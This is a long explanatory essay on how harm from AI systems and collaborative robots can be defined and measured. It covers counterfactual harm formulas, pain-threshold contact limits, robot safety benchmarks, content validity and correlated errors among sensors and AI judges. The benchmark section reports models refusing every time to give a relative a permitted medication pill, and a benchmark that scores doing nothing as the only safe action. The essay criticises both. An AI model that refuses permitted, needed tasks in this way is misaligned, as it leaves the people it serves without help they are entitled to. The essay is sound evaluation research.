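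Calculating the harm requires a model of why patients respond as they do. Richens and colleagues assume three independent traits. Half of patients are robust enough to recover untreated, 40 per cent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20 per cent are allergic to treatment 2. Treatment 1 fails only in patients who are resistant and not robust, who make up 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 per cent, of the total. They would all have died untreated, so the harm is zero. Treatment 2 kills everyone who is allergic, and half of those patients were robust, so the harm is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 per cent.

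| Share of patients who | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80% | 80% |
| Survive, but would have died untreated (benefit) | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have lived untreated (harm) | 0% | 10% |

In both columns, benefit minus harm is 30 points, which is the improvement over the 50 per cent survival rate without treatment. Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, the gain in expected utility (how good the outcome is for the person, averaged over the possibilities) equals expected benefit minus expected harm. An average therefore can't distinguish a large benefit with some harm from a smaller benefit with none.

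The general formula for the harm that an action a caused, given the context x and the outcome y, is

h = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here ā is a *default action*, y* is an outcome that might have followed from it, U is the person's utility, and P is the causal model's probability for each y*, given what actually happened. For each y*, we calculate how much better off the person would have been, counting zero if they would have been no better off. We then sum the results, weighted by probability.

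The calculated harm depends heavily on the choice of default. Suppose a patient gets no treatment and dies. If a passing bystander did nothing, the natural default is doing nothing, and the bystander's harm is zero. If a doctor did nothing although clinical guidelines required treatment 1, the natural default is treatment 1. This patient was evidently not robust, so there is a 60 per cent chance that treatment 1 would have worked, and the doctor's expected harm is 0.6 of a life. The results differ because the doctor had a duty to treat. A camera in the room might record the same thing in both cases, so someone has to add that duty to the calculation.

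### A rival definition

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default *utility* in place of a default action. On their definition, an action harms a person if two conditions hold:

- the outcome is worse for the person than the default utility;
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The causal claim is *contrastive*, meaning that it compares one action and its outcome with an alternative action and outcome. To test it, we switch to the alternative action and see whether the outcome changes. We may hold other facts fixed as they actually were, so the test differs from simply asking what would have happened.

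The main example Beckers and colleagues use is an automated car that detects a stationary car ahead. The crash is eight seconds away, but the driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence, injuring Bob less badly than if it had done nothing. The counterfactual comparative account therefore finds no harm if the only alternative is doing nothing. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the car never hit the stationary one. With that fixed and the swerve removed, Bob is unhurt, so the swerve harmed him, provided that the default is being unhurt. They add a third condition for *strict* harm, that the alternative would not really have turned out worse. The swerve doesn't meet this condition, so the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

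Bob replies that he could have steered around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If he is right and we add "alert Bob" to the list of options, the swerve becomes strict harm. He and the manufacturer could agree on every entry in the car's log and still disagree about whether the swerve harmed him.

In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) calculate that treatment 1 harms 16 per cent of patients and treatment 2 harms 20 per cent, compared with 0 and 10 per cent for Richens and colleagues. The 16 per cent are patients who die after treatment 1 but would have survived treatment 2 (0.2 × 0.8). The 20 per cent matches the share of patients whom treatment 2 kills, including those whom the disease would have killed anyway.

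Richens and colleagues object that medicine doesn't usually work this way. If a drug helps some patients less than another drug would, doctors call it less effective for them, and call it harmful only if it is worse than no treatment. That seems closer to ordinary usage, but no treatment seems an odd default when a hospital has both drugs available. Treatment 2 is worse on both accounts, so someone who only wants the less harmful drug needn't choose between the accounts. But anyone enforcing a "no harm" rule must choose, because treatment 1 passes on one account and fails on the other.

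### Why readings leave harm open

The argument that sensors cannot settle harm by themselves has three premises:

1. A sensor reading depends on what actually happened.
2. Whether an action harmed someone depends partly on what would have happened otherwise.
3. The same events, and even the same statistics over any number of cases, are compatible with different answers about what would have happened otherwise.

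If all three are true, readings settle harm only together with a causal model.

A mathematical proof supports the third premise. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, considers a website that shows each user one of two designs. Half of the users click with each design. Either the design makes no difference to anyone, or the new one gets half of the users to click and stops the other half from clicking. Nobody can see both designs for the first time, so no amount of data is enough to tell which is true. Kallus proves that data can determine the share of people a change makes worse off only in special cases where, for almost every group of people who look alike in the data, at least one of the two options would give everyone in the group the same outcome.

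The data still limit what the share of people harmed can be. If p₀ is the share who do well under the default and p₁ is the share who do well under the action, the share harmed is at least max{0, p₀ − p₁} and at most min{p₀, 1 − p₁}. For both treatments, p₀ is 0.5 and p₁ is 0.8, so the share harmed is between 0 and 20 per cent. The true values, 0 and 10 per cent, are both within this range.

Extra measurements can narrow the range, because we can apply the formula to each group of similar patients and average the results. Suppose half of the patients have a blood marker for robustness, and 90 per cent of patients with the marker would survive untreated, compared with 10 per cent of those without it. Suppose also that the marker is unrelated to resistance or allergy. Kallus's formula then gives the middle row below. The last row is for a marker that identifies robust patients perfectly.

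| What the trial records | Harm from treatment 1 | Harm from treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival only | 0–20% | 0–20% |
| Survival and an imperfect marker | 0–7% | 5–15% |
| Survival and a perfect marker | 0% | 10% |

Sensors can't record the outcome that failed to occur, but they can record traits that determine it, so the first premise doesn't make them useless here. Most real markers are imperfect, so researchers still work with ranges for the harm rate. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) includes a proof that dividing patients into two well-chosen groups is enough to reach the best possible upper or lower limit.

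A causal model can replace the range with a single figure, but only by adding an assumption. Richens and colleagues fit a model to trials of the antipsychotic aripiprazole and find a dose that cuts expected harm by 90 per cent while reducing the average improvement in symptoms by only 2 per cent. Their calculation assumes that a patient who does unusually well at one dose would also do unusually well at another. That may be reasonable, but a trial that gives each patient one dose can't confirm it.

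Every measurement needs some theory. Instruments can measure temperature, even though reading a thermometer requires knowing how mercury expands. Harm is different because a sensor's theory can usually be tested by looking more closely at the same case. An investigator at Warsaw, for example, could in principle have filmed the left wheel to see when it touched the runway. Testing whether a drug harmed a patient this way would require seeing what would have happened to the same patient without the drug, which no camera could film.

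The uncertainty varies widely, though. We know enough mechanics to say that a worker's finger would be intact if a robot arm hadn't closed on it, but we know much less about whether a patient would have recovered or whether Bob would have steered clear.

### What an AI system's behaviour reveals

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, Google DeepMind, 2025) examines what we can infer about how much harm an AI system expects its decisions to cause, if we can observe only its behaviour and the results. The paper treats the system as if it acts on an internal causal model, and assumes that this model is *grounded*, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where we observe the system. It also assumes that every outcome is either good or bad.

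Even under these favourable assumptions, an observer can only put limits on the expected harm, because different internal models fit the same behaviour but imply different amounts of harm. The paper's formula mistakenly uses the chance of a *good* outcome under the decision, where the definition of harm requires the chance of a bad one. For the two treatments, the printed formula gives a range of 30 to 50 per cent, which excludes both true values. The corrected formula gives 0 to 20 per cent, the same limits as Kallus's.

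A grounded medical system that recommends treatment 2 might therefore have a model on which the drug kills nobody who would otherwise live, or one on which everybody it kills would have lived. Its recommendations and their results would look the same in either case. This result concerns the harm the system expects, which may differ from the harm it causes. The observer does learn something about expected harm, but Bellot and colleagues prove a bleaker result about one kind of fairness, which compares a person's outcome with the one they would have had as a member of another group. The limits on that measure always span a full unit, however much behaviour anyone observes.

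### Injury without a comparison

Philosophers dispute the second premise. Elizabeth Harman proposes that we harm people when we cause them to be in states such as pain, disease, disability or death. These states are bad in themselves, so we can recognise them without comparing them with anything else. An X-ray, for example, shows a broken finger whatever would have happened otherwise.

Richens and colleagues give two answers. The first is that the word "cause" implies a comparison, since the standard formal ways of attributing an outcome to a cause depend on what would have happened without it. The second is that some harms don't leave anyone in a bad state. A thief who takes half of someone's lottery winnings harms them, even though they are still rich.

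The point about the lottery is convincing. The point about causation is weaker, because a defender of Harman could try to trace the physical process from the moving arm to the broken bone without asking about alternatives. That might work quite well for a robot with a force gauge and a camera, but it would show only that the arm broke the finger, not that it left the worker worse off overall, which matters if the arm was pulling the worker out of a fire.

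### Requiring "no injury" instead

An engineer might avoid the problem by replacing "no harm" with "no injury", which is much easier to check. An injury is something that happened, so one doctor can examine it and another can confirm it without either having to choose a default.

Kallus's limits also show when the replacement is safe. If nobody is injured, p₁ is 1 and the upper limit on harm of this kind is zero, whatever the true causal model. If almost nobody would be injured without the machine, the harm rate is close to the injury rate. Suppose that 99.9 per cent of warehouse shifts would pass without injury if the robot were switched off, and 99.5 per cent do with it running. The robot then harms someone in between 0.4 and 0.5 per cent of shifts, so the injury rate of 0.5 per cent is a good approximation. The range can be wide in medicine and driving, because people also die of diseases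 and crash cars when no AI is involved.

The replacement requirement forbids too much in emergencies. In an example from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, a rescuer breaks a drowning woman's arm while pulling her out of a river. A robot forbidden to injure anyone could not attempt that rescue. The replacement also leaves out losses of money, privacy or liberty, which the original requirement covered. And if it covers every injury in the building, the robot violates it when a worker falls off a ladder on the far side. The obvious fix is to forbid only injuries caused by the robot, but that brings back the causal question.

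A machine that can't distinguish the losses it causes from other losses may also behave strangely. Richens and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that manages Alice's investment, whose return is uncertain. One available trade would add exactly $10 to whatever she earns. An assistant that maximises her average return minus a penalty for its variance never makes this trade, whatever the size of the penalty. It either rescales her investment or cancels it, because it treats ordinary market swings as if it had caused them. An assistant with a large enough penalty for counterfactual harm makes the trade.

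They also prove a general result about objectives that depend only on the context, the action and the outcome, such as "no injury". If the person cares to some degree about outcomes, the environment can always change so that maximising the objective leads to needless harm, even after retraining. Harm is "needless" if another action would have been at least as good for the person on average, with less harm. The theorem doesn't establish how likely such a change is, so it is a reason to recheck the requirement in each new setting rather than abandon it.

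### One cause or a sum of parts

So far we have treated harm as a single quantity. Psychologists usually make a similar assumption about a construct, namely that it is *reflective*: one underlying attribute causes all of its indicators. Anxiety makes people's palms sweat and also makes their friends rate them as tense. In symbols, each indicator is

xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

where η is the construct, λᵢ is how strongly it affects the indicator, and εᵢ is error. The indicators correlate because they share a cause, and a tester can drop one without changing what the others measure.

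A *formative* construct is built from its indicators:

η = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Socioeconomic status is a common example. Researchers often compute it from income, education and occupation. Losing a well-paid job lowers someone's status, but it would be odd to say that the drop in status caused the job loss. The three parts don't need to correlate, and leaving one out changes the construct.

Harm seems to be mostly formative. A warehouse robot might crush a finger, burn someone when its battery overheats, or film workers while they change clothes. No hidden quantity of harm produces all three. Somebody also has to choose the weights, since correlations can't establish how many minor burns are as bad as a lost finger. Both formal definitions fit this reading. Richens and colleagues take the person's utility function as given, and Beckers and colleagues deliberately combine everything that makes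 up the outcome into one variable before assigning it a utility. Strictly speaking, harm is then a comparison between two such utilities.

Some parts of harm are reflective. The severity of a blow to the hand causes swelling, pain and loss of grip, so it makes sense to look for one factor behind those three. But a correlation between different kinds of harm may only mean that the same event tends to cause both, as when a fire burns people and destroys their belongings.

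Factor analysis explains the correlations among many indicators by a few common causes. Suppose a company applies it to the warehouse's incident records. Bruises, cuts and near misses all rise on busy shifts, so they would load heavily on one factor, while battery burns and privacy breaches would hardly load on it. Test developers often drop items that load weakly, which here would remove whole kinds of harm from the proxy.

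Internal consistency is misleading for the same reason. The usual measure, Cronbach's alpha, is

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total)

for k items. Take three unrelated kinds of harm, each with a variance of 1. Their total has a variance of 3, so alpha is exactly zero, even if the total covers everything that people care about. Now take three gauges that all register pressure on the hand, again with variances of 1, and correlate .9 with each other. Their total has a variance of 8.4 and alpha is .96, although they would all miss a burn.

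Under Borsboom's definition, a measure is valid only if the attribute it measures exists and causes the variation in its measurements. By this definition, no instrument is a valid measure of harm as a whole, because a total doesn't cause its own parts and an outcome that never occurred can't affect a sensor. But broken fingers and allergies exist and affect X-rays and blood tests. Someone who accepts the definition can test whether each of those instruments is valid, and then calculate harm from their readings using a causal model, a default and a set of weights, none of which comes from a sensor.

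## What a safety proxy leaves out and what else it responds to

A robot that works beside people without a fence will sometimes touch them, so its makers need to know how hard it may press. Contact limits set a maximum for each part of the body, and they are among the few working definitions of "no harm" that come from experiments on people. They also illustrate both threats to validity that Messick named, because they leave out most kinds of harm (construct underrepresentation) and depend partly on things other than harm (construct-irrelevant variance).

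### How hard a robot may press

The International Organization for Standardization published the limits in 2016 in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates that text. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022), the rule is that an unintended contact must not stress the body beyond the onset of pain or cause even a slight injury. The limits cover 29 points on the body. They treat impacts, in which the force rises and falls quickly, separately from pinching, in which the robot keeps pressing.

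Pain is the proxy for injury here. Researchers know much less about where slight injury begins than about where pain begins, because they cannot ethically press on volunteers hard enough to injure them.

Some of the limits came from a University of Mainz study, described in *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* from DGUV, the umbrella body for Germany's statutory accident insurers. The researchers pressed a small plunger against 29 points on 100 healthy adults, steadily increasing the force until it hurt. At the chewing muscle, the median threshold was 15 newtons, roughly the weight of a 1.5 kg bag, and the middle 80 per cent of people ranged from 9 to 26. At the pad of the index finger, the median was 58 newtons, with a range from 35 to 102.

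The limits for impacts and for blunt surfaces had a weaker basis, because the specification's drafters estimated them from earlier literature. Behrens and colleagues therefore tested 112 people at 28 points on the body. For pinching, an operator turned a crank that pushed a plunger forward at a millimetre a second, and the subject pressed a switch at the first slight pain. For impacts, a weighted pendulum struck the subject a little faster each time until the subject said stop. The table gives some of the limits Behrens and colleagues propose for blunt surfaces.

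| Body point | Pinching | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Temple | 60 N | 90 N |
| Chewing muscle | 40 N | 70 N |
| Breastbone | 80 N | 110 N |
| Abdomen | 60 N | 90 N |
| Index finger pad | 150 N | 390 N |
| Thigh | 140 N | 200 N |

"Onset of pain" suggests that a contact within the limits won't hurt, but most people would feel it. Each limit is the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds, so about three quarters of people already feel slight pain at that load. Behrens and colleagues chose this percentile because the specification's own pressure limits for pinching use it. They model the share of people whose threshold is at or below a load y as

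F(y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ln y − β₀ − β₁x) / α))

where x is the proportion of men in the workforce, and β₀, β₁ and α are fitted separately for each body point. The proposed limits assume that 70 per cent of workers are men. For pinching at the breastbone, β₀ is 3.61, β₁ is 0.64 and α is 0.30. At the proposed limit of 80 newtons, the formula implies that 61 per cent of men and 93 per cent of women would feel pain, though the figure for women rests on only about a dozen of them.

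A limit that most people find painful can still prevent injury, because pain usually comes first. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling starts at about three times the load at which pain starts, and none of their own subjects was injured. But pain doesn't always come before injury. The Mainz researchers found 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements, even though they stopped each measurement at the first pain.

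Pain thresholds also vary for reasons that may have nothing to do with injury. Metalworkers in the Mainz study had higher thresholds than other people, perhaps because their tissue is tougher or perhaps because they are used to knocks. If they are only used to knocks, a limit based on their thresholds would let a robot press harder even though they are injured just as easily as other people.

The way researchers measure pressure may matter even more. Behrens and colleagues repeated the Mainz pinching test on 11 people, using an identical plunger with a pressure-sensitive film on its face. At the 90th percentile, the Mainz pressures were on average 2.8 times as high. For the abdomen, they were 335 newtons per square centimetre against 49. Behrens and colleagues doubt the Mainz figure for the abdomen, because such a pressure should go with a force of about 335 newtons, and the Mainz researchers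 reported 36. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) reports results from 90 Korean men that were on average only about 20 per cent higher than those of Behrens and colleagues. Eleven people is a small group, but a gap as large as the one with Mainz suggests that some pressure limits partly reflect how researchers processed the film readings.

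### What the contact limits omit

The experiments covered one kind of event, a single press or blow from a fairly smooth object. That leaves out a lot:

- **Sharp tools.** The specification doesn't allow sharp shapes on the robot's surface, so the researchers didn't test them. A knife in the gripper can cut someone at a force far below any of these limits.
- **Falls.** Straps and vacuum cushions held the subjects' bodies in place. A painless shove could still knock a worker off a step.
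- **Repeated strain.** Each limit applies to one contact, but a worker might get the same bump a hundred times in a shift. The Mainz bruises appeared only from the second round of measurements onwards, which hints that repetition matters.
- **Fear.** Behrens and colleagues gave their subjects sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds, so that they wouldn't tense up. A worker who sees the arm coming may jump back into a shelf, or come to dread the job.
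- **Delayed effects.** The researchers looked for skin damage and tenderness, not for problems that appear weeks later.
- **Other bodies and other places.** The volunteers were healthy and mostly of working age, and DGUV warns against applying the results to sick people. Doctors ruled out tests on the neck, so Behrens and colleagues estimated its limits by multiplying those for the temple by 1.2.

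A standard can deal with some of these hazards through other rules, such as rules on tools or workplace layout. The omissions matter when someone treats a passed contact test as evidence that a robot does no harm. The test also fails some robots that would injure nobody. A robot that pinches a thigh with 200 newtons of force is well over the proposed limit, but it probably wouldn't cause a bruise if bruising starts at three times the pain threshold.

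### Broader definitions of harm

A contact limit would not stop a robot from dropping a phone into a bowl of water. Developers now use general-purpose AI models such as GPT and Claude to control robots, and the hazards often depend on what the objects are and what people use them for. Researchers who test these systems have had to write broader definitions of harm.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark that draws on injury reports from emergency departments at about 100 American hospitals. In one report, a three-year-old had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. An AI model turns each report into a short scenario with a possible action, such as alerting the grandmother. Five people then judge which injury is most likely, how severe it would be and whether the action would help, and the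 model being tested has to match their answers. The benchmark has 319 written scenarios and 287 generated videos. It also has 164 images that test whether a model respects a robot's physical constraints, such as the weight it can lift.

Emergency departments treat many burns and poisonings, but few back injuries that develop over years and no losses of privacy. Their records also contain little about hazards that only a robot would create. Jindal and colleagues chose these records because waiting for robots to injure people would be slow and lead to deaths. They also discarded scenarios on which the raters disagreed, which makes the answer key more reliable but removes borderline cases, where good judgement is hardest.

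Some wrong answers on ASIMOV-2.0 come from weaknesses other than a poor grasp of danger. In the image test, a model violates a constraint if any point it marks falls inside a box around a forbidden object, so a model that understands a weight limit but points inaccurately can also fail. The models that Jindal and colleagues tested in 2025 recognised risks less accurately in videos than in text. That difference is largely irrelevant if the construct is knowledge of what is dangerous, but very relevant if it is the ability to prevent injuries.

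*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) evaluates what robots do in 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks on a real arm, with silicone knives and a mannequin in place of a person. Human reviewers label a run "harm" if damage occurred or would probably have occurred without intervention. The label applies both to an arm that is about to hit a person and to one that strikes the tabletop. In some kinds of task, trying to grasp a hazardous object counts as harm, even if the robot then stops. A robot that picks up a phone, detects the water and puts the phone back therefore gets the same label as one that drops it in the water.

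Zhu and colleagues chose a single label because judging how close each run came to damage would be subjective. Near misses are also far more common than injuries, so counting them gives useful information from fewer runs. The label is a reasonable measure of dangerous conduct but a poor measure of harm, because the reported "harm rate" adds together ruined phones, near misses and blows to people.

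The same scoring does not count harm caused by doing nothing. In one group of tasks, a user asks the robot to put a single permitted pill into a relative's drink. In some versions the pill is a blood pressure medicine or a blood thinner. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused every time, and these refusals are scored as safe but incomplete. If the relative depended on the robot for the medicine, missing it could be dangerous.

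In *ROBOSHACKLES*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) go further and treat inaction as the only safe response. They show a model hazardous scenes and count its output as safe only if it commands almost no movement. This measure would rate a robot as safe if it kept a knife pressed against someone's hand and unsafe if it drew the knife back. Training reduced one model's rate of unsafe actions from 98.92 to 9.67 per cent, but a program that always output zeros would achieve 0 per cent.

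In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) replace human judgement with conditions that software can check in a simulator, such as a minimum distance from an object or a maximum contact force. They introduce faults, for example by making an object slippery or delaying one arm, then check the conditions throughout the run and separately record whether the robot completes its task. In 82 of 515 valid tests in their main comparison, the robot completed its task but broke a safety condition along the way, which a check of the final result alone would have missed.

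Not all of the 82 violations look dangerous, though. In one run, Tian and colleagues changed the instruction "place the container on the plate" to "place the plate on the container". The robot at first released the container outside the tolerance of 5 cm horizontally and 3 cm vertically from the plate's centre. The task check later recorded success, but the run still counts as a safety failure. A container slightly off its plate isn't dangerous unless, for example, it holds something hot or stands near the table's edge.

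Tian and colleagues state that their definition excludes physical quantities that the simulator doesn't model, long-term effects, and anything that needs a value judgement. They also count a run as a safety failure only if the robot encountered the challenge that the fault was meant to create. Because of this rule, their report of no safety failures in 600 runs without faults doesn't show how often the robots would break a safety condition unprompted.

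### Proxies of proxies

Benchmarks for other AI systems have similar problems. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 of them. Of these, 81 per cent test only for known risks with predefined triggers, such as a fixed set of prompts. For 79 per cent, the main or only result is a proportion of passes and failures, and 68 per cent use isolated exchanges of one prompt and one response. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicative.

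Testing for known risks is reasonable. Contact limits do this, and a robot that crushes fingers should fail them. But people are wrong to treat a good score on known risks as a sign of general safety.

Yu and colleagues argue that these benchmarks measure a proxy of a proxy. Developers replace an abstract idea such as safety with a set of prompts, then reduce the responses to a number. Each step can lose part of the original meaning. For example, if a model's toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, nobody knows whether its users' exposure to harm has halved.

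One paper suggests multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests. In its example, the older model Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 per cent of benchmark requests about self-harm and 84.8 per cent of those for sexual content. Requests about self-harm made up 0.05 per cent of a sample of real conversations, and requests for sexual content 5.93 per cent. The estimated exposure is therefore 0.022 × 0.0005, or about 1 in 90,000 queries, for self-harm, and 0.152 × 0.0593, or about 1 in 110, for sexual content. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula.) This improves on the raw refusal rates, but it assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as benchmark requests, and it doesn't measure whether anyone was hurt.

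Contact limits are also proxies for other proxies. Engineers replace "no harm" with "no injury", then with "little or no pain", then with a percentile of pain thresholds, and finally with a force reading. Here, though, researchers have tested several of the steps on people, so we have some idea of how much those steps leave out.

### Checking a proxy against a list of hazards

Psychologists use a *content-validity study* to check whether a test covers what it should. A company could do the same for a warehouse robot before running any tests.

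The company would first write down which people, places and kinds of harm the requirement covers, including cleaners and visitors, who are easy to forget. It would then list the hazards, using sources that are likely to miss different things: injury records, near-miss reports, repair logs, safety standards, and a walk around the building with people who work there. Next it would group the hazards, for instance by cause, by who is at risk and by stage of work, and draw test situations from every group. If it samples situations in proportion to how often they arise, it can estimate everyday risk. If it samples more heavily from rare but severe groups, it learns more about those, but has to reweight the results before quoting an overall rate.

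Experts working separately then judge how relevant each test is. A common summary is the content validity ratio,

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

where N is the number of experts and n is the number who call the test essential. It ranges from −1 to 1. If nine out of ten experts think it essential to measure how hard the arm presses on a thigh, the ratio is 0.8. If only three think so about a container that is 6 cm off centre, it is −0.4, and the company would probably drop that test.

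Relevance ratings can identify tests that don't belong, but not hazards that the tests miss. Twenty tests of contact force might all get a perfect ratio even if no test covered falls or burns. So the experts also have to go through the list of hazards and name the test that would detect each one, to find any hazard that has no test.

The choice of experts affects the result of a validity study. Tian and colleagues did part of such a study when they collected 107 pieces of evidence about robot failures from 15 papers. Two experts in robotics and software testing checked how the evidence had been sorted, and 81 pieces remained as direct support for the failure categories. A doctor or a warehouse worker might have asked about repeated strain. Experts may also disagree for good reasons. Yu and colleagues point out that when demographic groups rate the same scenario differently, the difference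 shows whose values a benchmark reflects, and a team that deletes disputed items loses that information.

A content-validity study can't cover hazards that nobody listed. A company can roughly estimate how many there are by having two teams list hazards independently. Suppose one team finds 30 hazards, the other finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60 per cent. If it also found 60 per cent of all hazards, there are 24/0.6, or 40, in total. The two lists together contain 36, which leaves about four that neither team found. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams are likely to miss a hazard that is hard to think of.

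Zhu and colleagues deal with the same problem by having people watch every run. They accept that they can't define every hazard in advance, so their reviewers label any actual damage as harm even if no rule describes it. This can catch a hazard missing from the list, but only if it turns up in one of the scenes they chose to build.

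## What agreement between several measures shows

If readings from a camera and a force gauge both suggest that nobody got hurt, their agreement is reassuring only to the extent that the two sensors would go wrong in different ways. Similarly, when two teams list hazards separately, the overlap between their lists gives a good estimate of what both missed only if the teams tend to miss different things.

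### A matrix of properties and methods

Scores on any test can vary because of the trait it measures or the method it uses. Two questionnaires may correlate because they measure the same trait, or only because some people say yes to everything. To separate these explanations, *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposes measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table, the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*.

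A small version for a robot arm needs two properties: whether a person is near the arm, and whether contact is forceful. A camera can measure both if software estimates distance from the image and force from how abruptly the arm stops. A range sensor, which times reflected pulses of light, also measures nearness, and a gauge in the wrist measures force. Suppose a company records all four readings in several thousand ten-second windows and gets the following correlations (the figures are invented). The numbers in brackets are reliabilities.

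| | Near (camera) | Forceful (camera) | Near (range sensor) | Forceful (gauge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near (camera) | (.90) | | | |
| Forceful (camera) | .35 | (.80) | | |
| Near (range sensor) | **.75** | .20 | (.95) | |
| Forceful (gauge) | .20 | **.60** | .25 | (.95) |

The bold figures are correlations between two ways of measuring the same property. They should be high, which would be *convergent* evidence. The other correlations compare different properties and should be lower, which would be *discriminant* evidence. They needn't be zero here, because the arm can press hard on someone only when it is close to them.

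Campbell and Fiske set more exact conditions. Each bold figure should be well above zero and higher than the correlations between different properties measured in different ways, which are .20 or .25 here. Preferably, it should also be higher than the correlations between different properties measured in the same way, such as the .35 between the two camera estimates. The properties should also show the same pattern of correlations whichever methods the researcher uses, though checking this requires at least three properties.

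Now suppose the lighting varies, and in poor light the software overestimates both how near people are and how hard the arm is pressing. The two camera estimates might then correlate at .80. The camera's estimate of nearness might correlate at only .30 with the range sensor, and its estimate of force at only .20 with the gauge. This is a strong method effect, because the camera estimates depend more on the light than on either property. Someone with only the camera would see the .80 and might conclude that people who come near the arm usually get pressed hard.

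Campbell and Fiske found strong method effects in most of the studies they examined. In a 1934 study, classmates' ratings of a child's courtesy correlated .74 with their ratings of the child's honesty, but only .13 with the child's courtesy score on a word-association test. The test was also unreliable, which lowers its correlations. In experiments with animals on an activity wheel, hunger and thirst scores correlated .87, about as strongly as each correlated with a repeat of the same measurement.

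Two methods are rarely fully independent. If the camera and the range sensor are both mounted on the arm, vibration may affect both and raise all the correlations between them, including the bold one. So the size of a bold figure matters less than how much it exceeds the figures around it.

AI benchmarks need the same comparison. Two tests of mathematical reasoning may agree only because larger language models do better on almost any test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that the capability standard factor models extract from benchmark scores is often a stand-in for model size.

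### When every sensor misses the same event

Most windows are uneventful, so the correlations in the matrix provide little information about how often all the sensors miss the same harmful event, and that rate matters more for safety than the correlations do.

Suppose that each of three sensors misses 1 per cent of harmful events. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given event is

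0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's misses come from a shared cause that disables all three at once, such as a fault in their common power supply. This happens in 0.1 per cent of harmful events, and the remaining misses, at 0.9 per cent for each sensor, are still independent. The chance becomes about

0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001

or one in a thousand. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause, so a fourth sensor on the same power supply would make almost no difference.

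This thousandfold change would barely show in the usual measures of agreement. Any two sensors agree on 98.0 per cent of harmful events if their misses are independent, and on 98.2 per cent with the shared cause. The correlation between their misses rises only from 0 to about 0.1.

A company could detect a shared cause of this size by staging a few thousand harmful events with dummies. But to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one event in a million gets past all three sensors, it would have to stage about three million events with none getting past all three. Butler and Finelli similarly conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs, experiments can't justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently.

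That assumption is the basis of *N-version programming*, in which several teams each write a version of the same program and the computer uses the majority output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested it at failure rates high enough to measure. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs from a single specification. Each program decided whether radar echoes justified launching an interceptor missile, and each had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a program that had already passed several million cases.

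Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99 per cent of cases. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of them eight programs failed at once.

The programmers had made some of the same mistakes. Four had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Some had forgotten that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, and had checked for only one. Programs from both universities shared faults, so having different teachers and colleagues hadn't prevented them. Knight and Leveson suspect that some parts of a problem are harder for everybody. They point out that they studied one small program, and that voting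 can still improve reliability, though perhaps by less than it would if the programs failed independently. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes renewed interest in the method now that AI has made programs cheap to write.

### AI judges with the same blind spots

Developers often use language models as *judges* to grade other models' outputs, and may trust a verdict more if several judges agree. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially models that are accurate or come from the same developer.

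One way to express the loss is as an effective number of judges. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, their average error rate is as uncertain as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. However many judges someone adds, this number can't exceed 1/ρ. The table gives results from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, and from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

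| Study and panel | Judges | Correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues: five smaller open models, each prompted in two ways | 10 | .21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | .56 | 1.4 |
| Same three judges, on a safety dataset | 3 | .60 | 1.4 |
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | .39 | 2.2 |

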